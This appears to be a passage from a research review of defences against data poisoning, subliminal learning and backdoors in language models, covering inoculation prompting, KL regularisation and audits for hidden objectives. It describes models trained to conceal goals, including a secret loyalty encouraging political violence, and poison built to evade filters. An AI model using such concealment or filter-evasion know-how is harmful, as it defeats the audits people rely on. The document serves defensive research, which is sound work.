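Adding clean text should weaken a general bias, but the amount needed is large. If all 50,000 answers in a set are biased, reducing the biased share to 10% takes 450,000 clean answers. A defender who has that many could usually discard the suspect set instead. Dilution makes more sense when the biased text is already a small part of the data or contains information unavailable elsewhere.

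Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made a model switch from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data, and they drew no firm conclusion about how long the clean training would need to last.

Records of where the text came from let a defender drop everything from a source that later proves biased. For generated text, the records should include the model that wrote it, the instructions that model was given, the data it was trained on, and who selected the examples. Few collections of web text have such records.

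Questioning the teacher is a poor way to predict how much bias its students will acquire. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on documents that stated it. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about equally biased, but greatly reduced how much of the bias their students acquired. First-person statements strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened its effect on students. A harmless result with one student also doesn't show that the data is safe for others, since some models pass on a preference much more readily than they acquire one.

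The most direct remedy is to keep the questions and have a trusted model write new answers. Control experiments by Draganov and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. The teacher in these experiments received the same questions and the same request for short answers, but not the biasing instruction. Students trained on its answers named the targets at rates near zero.

Rewriting the old answers is less effective than having a model answer the questions without seeing them, because a rewrite keeps many of the biased teacher's choices. In one example, the teacher listed ice, bin liners and extension cords as things people forget to buy for a party. The rewrite changed "bin liners" to "trash bags", which removed the British wording but kept the same three items.

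Generating new answers may introduce the trusted model's own biases, and any facts that only the old answers contained will be lost. If the budget is limited, it makes sense to start with open-ended prompts. In the mixing test, 5,000 biased answers to very open-ended prompts made Gemma 3 name Catholicism more than half the time, while the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts left the rate below 20%.

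### Describing the unwanted trait during training

Sometimes a defender has to train on the biased text as it is. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) recommend giving the training examples a system prompt that openly asks for the unwanted trait, and removing that prompt when the model is in use.

In the simplest test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Training with the added prompt "You always speak in Spanish" produced a model that often wrote in capitals but almost always replied in English. Training with a prompt about capitals instead produced a model that wrote Spanish with normal capitalization.

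The likely reason is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so the model has less to learn from it. Suppose the model gives a biased word a probability of 10% without the prompt and 80% with it. The loss on that word falls from 2.3 to 0.22, and the gradient that raises the word's score, which is proportional to one minus its probability, falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

Tan and colleagues also tested the method on three datasets that each teach a narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, and make the model malicious in general as a side effect. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training prevented most of the general malice in models trained on each dataset, but the models still learned the narrow habits.

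The method can work against backdoors even when the trigger is unknown. In a set of 12,000 coding examples, half contained a trigger and insecure code. A prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when "an unusual token" appears greatly weakened the backdoor without specifying the token or which examples were poisoned. A prompt for evil behaviour that didn't mention a trigger was much less effective.

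The prompt must describe the unwanted trait fairly accurately. In one case, a prompt that mentioned writing code, but not that the code was insecure, had no protective effect. The trait can also return after training, since some system prompts still made the protected models behave maliciously. In one test, the prompt about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 less likely to learn to write in capital letters. For subliminal learning, the problem in this section, the evidence is weakest, and Tan and colleagues report only "signs of life".

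### Recovering a description from the data

A defender who doesn't know the trait can try to recover it from the dataset. Hu and colleagues start from the observation that the teacher's own instruction should predict its answers better than any other prompt. Their method, SALVE, searches for such a prompt without changing the model's weights:

1. Replace the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors, and adjust them until the model predicts the suspect answers as well as possible.
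2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into readable text.
3. Build the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, generate 64 possible continuations and keep the four that best predict a sample of 256 answers.

The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teacher models with a favourite animal. One recovered prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven other search methods never named the animal, but an earlier method that also asks the model to put the vectors into words named it in 17 runs. SALVE also worked on data that did not change the student under ordinary training, so it can reveal a hidden bias before a different training recipe activates it.

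The method was less reliable on preference data selected to encourage sycophancy or malice. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that let a second model infer the trait. Randomly selected data almost always produced generic prompts.

The researchers had planted an effect in each of these datasets. A single recovered prompt may capture only the strongest of several biases, and the model can make things up. For example, one recovered prompt about flattery included a remark about carbohydrates. A defender should treat a recovered prompt as a lead to investigate.

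The recovered text could also serve as an inoculation prompt, though Hu and colleagues did not test this. In the ideal case, the student is a copy of the teacher's model and the defender trains it with the teacher's exact instruction in the prompt. The student's predictions then already match the teacher's, so on average training would not change them. An approximate description of the instruction should reduce the pressure to learn the bias. If the description also covered a useful habit, such as giving short answers, the student would learn less of that too.

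### Keeping the student close to the original model

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, use a method that doesn't require a description of the trait. They penalise the student for moving away from the original model early in training:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ · KL(original model, student).

The KL term measures how much the two models' predictions for the next word differ. The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes over the data and then falls steadily to zero.

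They tested this on five models, using number sequences and worked solutions to maths problems, both written by teacher models with a favourite animal. The table shows average changes from the original model, in percentage points.

| Training | Target animal, number sequences | Target animal, maths solutions | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +3.0 | +3.3 | +23.0 |
| With early penalty | +0.2 | +0.9 | +22.2 |

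The results behind these averages differ widely between models. In Gemma 3, the maths solutions still raised the probability of the target animal by 4.1 points with the penalty, compared with 13.3 without it. In Llama 3, the penalty reduced the gain in maths accuracy from 34.8 points to 27.5. Applying the penalty late in training, paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers all worked less well.

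The teacher and student in these tests were versions of the same model, and most of the biases were weak to begin with. The results therefore don't show that the penalty would stop a strong bias from passing between different models in ordinary text. The title of *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* is a further warning, since the penalty is a form of regularisation. The method also depends on the original model being clean, because the penalty preserves any bias already in it.

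## Testing whether the recovered model is sound

Yanagisawa and colleagues could measure how well their penalty worked because they had planted the bias. A defender usually doesn't know what is wrong with a model, so they have to judge a repair from comparisons, ordinary tests and audits.

### Three comparisons

The defender should compare the recovered model with three others of the same design:

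- a model trained on the trusted set alone
- a model trained on all the data with no defence
- a model trained on fully clean data.

Suppose these three models are 60%, 45% and 95% accurate, and the recovered model is 58% accurate. The recovered model is 13 points better than the undefended one but 2 points worse than the one trained only on trusted data, so the defender would have done better to throw the untrusted data away. Koh and colleagues note that anyone with enough trusted data can train on it alone and avoid the poisoning problem.

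The trusted-only model should have every advantage that the defence has, such as pretrained weights and careful tuning. Some published tests, including those of the image-repair method ECLIPSE, don't compare the defence with a trusted-only model. When researchers do compare them, the defence sometimes loses, as distillation did on CIFAR-100 with 5% trusted data.

Comparing the recovered model with one trained on fully clean data shows how much accuracy is still missing. A real defender can't train that clean model, but can test the recovery method on a similar clean dataset contaminated in the suspected way. If the original data may contain a trigger, the test should measure attack success as well as accuracy.

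### Keeping test data separate and clean

The defender should split the trusted set into three parts, one for the repair, one for choosing its settings and one for a single test at the end. The final test needs separate examples because a setting chosen for its high score looks more accurate than it is. Suppose a defender tries 20 settings, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on the same 100 examples. Chance typically moves each score by about 4 points. If these chance errors were independent, the highest score would be about 87%.

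Tuning on contaminated data can favour the worse model. With two classes and a share f of the tuning labels flipped at random, a model with a true accuracy of a gets a measured accuracy of

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f.

| Tuning labels flipped | Measured accuracy of a 90% accurate model | Measured accuracy of an 80% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 74% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
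| 80% | 26% | 32% |

At 20%, the better model still scores higher, though by a smaller margin, but at 80% the defender would pick the worse one. Altered inputs cause a similar problem, because a network that relies on the perturbations does best on perturbed tuning images. If the tuning images carry a trigger and the attacker's label, a model that keeps the backdoor scores higher than one that has lost it. Poison in the trusted set can distort the final test in the same ways.

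Published results can hide this difficulty. Koh and colleagues used clean data to choose the strength of their defender's regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and acknowledge that a real defender would have only the contaminated set. The choice matters because a stronger penalty generally increased the error the poison caused when the filter removed points far from the centre of their class.

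### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose a model gives no bad answers in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The bound is about 10% with 30 trials, 1% with 300, and 0.1% with 3,000. It applies only to inputs like those in the test, and three answers to the same question provide less evidence than answers to three different questions.

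The bound does not cover an unknown trigger. If one ordinary input in a million contains the trigger, 300 random trials have a 0.03% chance of including it. The failure rate on ordinary inputs is tiny, but an attacker can add the trigger to every input.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) show how large the difference can be in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit a particular politician. The models did this only for users who already held extreme views favourable to that politician. In new conversations with such users, the models encouraged these acts about 70% of the time.

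The researchers then questioned the models without naming the politician. They used five techniques and three levels of knowledge about what might be hidden, with 30 answers for each combination. Each model gave 450 answers, and none revealed the loyalty. If all 450 were independent, the upper bound on the rate of revealing answers would be 0.7%. But they came from only 150 different prompts, so 2% is a safer figure. Either bound may be right for questions like these, but it doesn't apply to the conversations in which the model fails 70% of the time.

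### Poison designed to pass the filters

A defence can also pass a test because the poison in the test was too easy to find. Koh and colleagues tried existing attacks that ignored filters, and the filters stopped all of them. They then designed three new attacks to get past five filters:

- two that use distance from the class centre, as in the tests by Steinhardt and colleagues
- one that removes points that a model trained on all the data fits badly
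- one that removes points outside the main directions in which the data vary
- one that removes points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

The table shows the strongest result reported for each dataset, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. All the models are linear classifiers, and each filter discarded 5% of every class. The attacker didn't know which filter the defender would use, so the last column gives the error with whichever filter worked best.

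| Dataset | Poisoned examples | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or not | about 124 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 750 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 54 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | about 390 | 0.7% | little change |
| All ten handwritten digits | 1,800 | 7.5% | 13.7% |

The attacks put the poison in a few tight clusters, so that each bad point has close neighbours and looks normal to the last filter. Koh and colleagues prove that, for common two-class linear models and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, an attacker needs only two distinct points, one in each class, repeated many times. The attacks also search for the most harmful points that still lie within the distance limits of the other filters.

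Two of the attacks also choose the bad model, or decoy, in advance. The attacker trains the decoy on the clean data plus some wrongly labelled examples, then looks for poison that will push the defender's model towards it. The decoy fits the poison well, so the poison no longer stands out as a poor fit. One attack on the Enron emails raised the error to 23.7% with a decoy, but to only 10.0% without one. The fastest attack took 27 seconds to raise the error to 17%.

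These attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training early, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the filter for badly fitted points prevented much of the damage. The results cover only linear models, and Koh and colleagues expect such attacks to be harder to analyse for neural networks.

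### Testing against a poisoner who knows the defence

The lesson for defenders is to test every defence against a poisoner who knows how it works. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, proposes a procedure for doing this with two teams:

1. The defending team builds its best filters and audits, then stops changing them.
2. The attacking team tries to plant harmful behaviour that these miss. If it fails, it gets more power, such as adding more data, practising against the filters or inspecting the model during training.
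3. When an attack succeeds, the attacking team stops changing it and the defending team improves its methods.
4. If the defending team still can't win, it gets more help, such as secrecy about its filters or records of where the data came from.

The aim is a defence that also stops new attacks, because one tuned only to the most recent attack may fail against a different one.

Later evaluations support the rule. Anani and colleagues got poison past De-Pois by copying its critic, and none of the 11 data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tested reliably stopped their biased text. Data checks can still catch more obvious poison. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate random training conversations for signs of concern. It identified poisoned ones even when they made up only 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. The poisoned conversations openly encouraged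 extreme acts, and a poisoner who expected the check could try to write subtler ones.

### Questioning a language model

Draganov and colleagues also audited the models they had trained on biased text. They asked the models direct questions, such as "What's your favorite thing?", or had them complete an answer that began, for example, "My loyalty is to". GPT-5 then judged whether anything was suspicious. The table shows how often it flagged models with a general bias towards Reagan and models in which hints of Reagan trigger a preference for Catholicism.

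| Model | Questions, general bias | Questions, triggered bias | Prefilled answers, general bias | Prefilled answers, triggered bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% | not available | not available |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% | not available | not available |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 30% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Direct questions were good at detecting the general bias, but they also made the clean model look suspicious in 30% of evaluations. Some of the questions, such as one asking what the model should remember not to mention, invite odd answers. A defender therefore needs a clean model of the same kind for comparison. The only clean model tested here was a Gemma 3, so it is unclear how often a clean GPT-4.1 or OLMo 2 would also look suspicious.

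The judge also rarely identified the cause. With the general bias, its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the direct-question evaluations for GPT-4.1 and 30% for Gemma 3, but never for the other two. With the triggered bias, they never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model holds long conversations with another, barely distinguished biased models from the clean one. On its ten-point scale for behaviour that needs attention, the models with a general bias scored 6.2 to 7.8 with the standard instructions, and the clean model scored 6.4.

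Knowing what to look for helps somewhat. When Lamerton and Roger gave their auditor the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers from their three main models. The auditor had detected nothing when it was told which users activated the behaviour but not whom it favoured.

### Audits that look inside the model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, could reveal the objective.

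One model and four teams are too few to show which tools work best. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models, built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour among them and trained not to confess. An investigating agent examined each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format.

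Tools that read or change the model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but reduced it by about 4 points on models with stronger training against confession. The agent sometimes followed false leads or saw relevant features without working out what they meant.

Success also depended on how a model acquired the behaviour. Average success across tools was 51.3% for models that were trained on documents describing their behaviour and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% for models that were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Biased answers in a training set are more like example conversations, so audits of poisoned models may be closer to the harder case.

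Repairing a model by distillation can make it even harder to audit. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless habits in small language models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They then distilled each habit into a student of a different design and matched how often teacher and student showed it. The habit was generally much harder to detect in the students with tools that read the models' internal activity. A clean internal audit of a distilled model is therefore weaker evidence of soundness than the same result for its teacher.

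A newer method looks for prompts close to an unknown trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour, because the prompts don't trigger it. The score of a new prompt x is

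score(x) = Σ ‖copy's activity − suspect's activity‖,

where the sum runs over the layers.

In one test, a model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activity, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that came close to it scored 3.7 above. The weaker signal matters more to a defender, who is unlikely to guess the exact trigger.

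Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight models with backdoors. The rankings scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on a measure where 1 means that the ten highest-ranked groups are in the ideal order, while random order scored about 0.01 to 0.02. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, and a real collection might contain nothing close to a trigger such as a meaningless password.

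They also tested the method against a poisoner who knew how it worked and trained the suspect model to keep its internal activity close to the public model's on prompts that nearly matched the trigger. This poisoner could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

The defender can look for a possible trigger in the highest-scoring prompts and test it directly. If 300 varied inputs containing it produce no bad answers, the 1% bound applies to that trigger, but not to any other.
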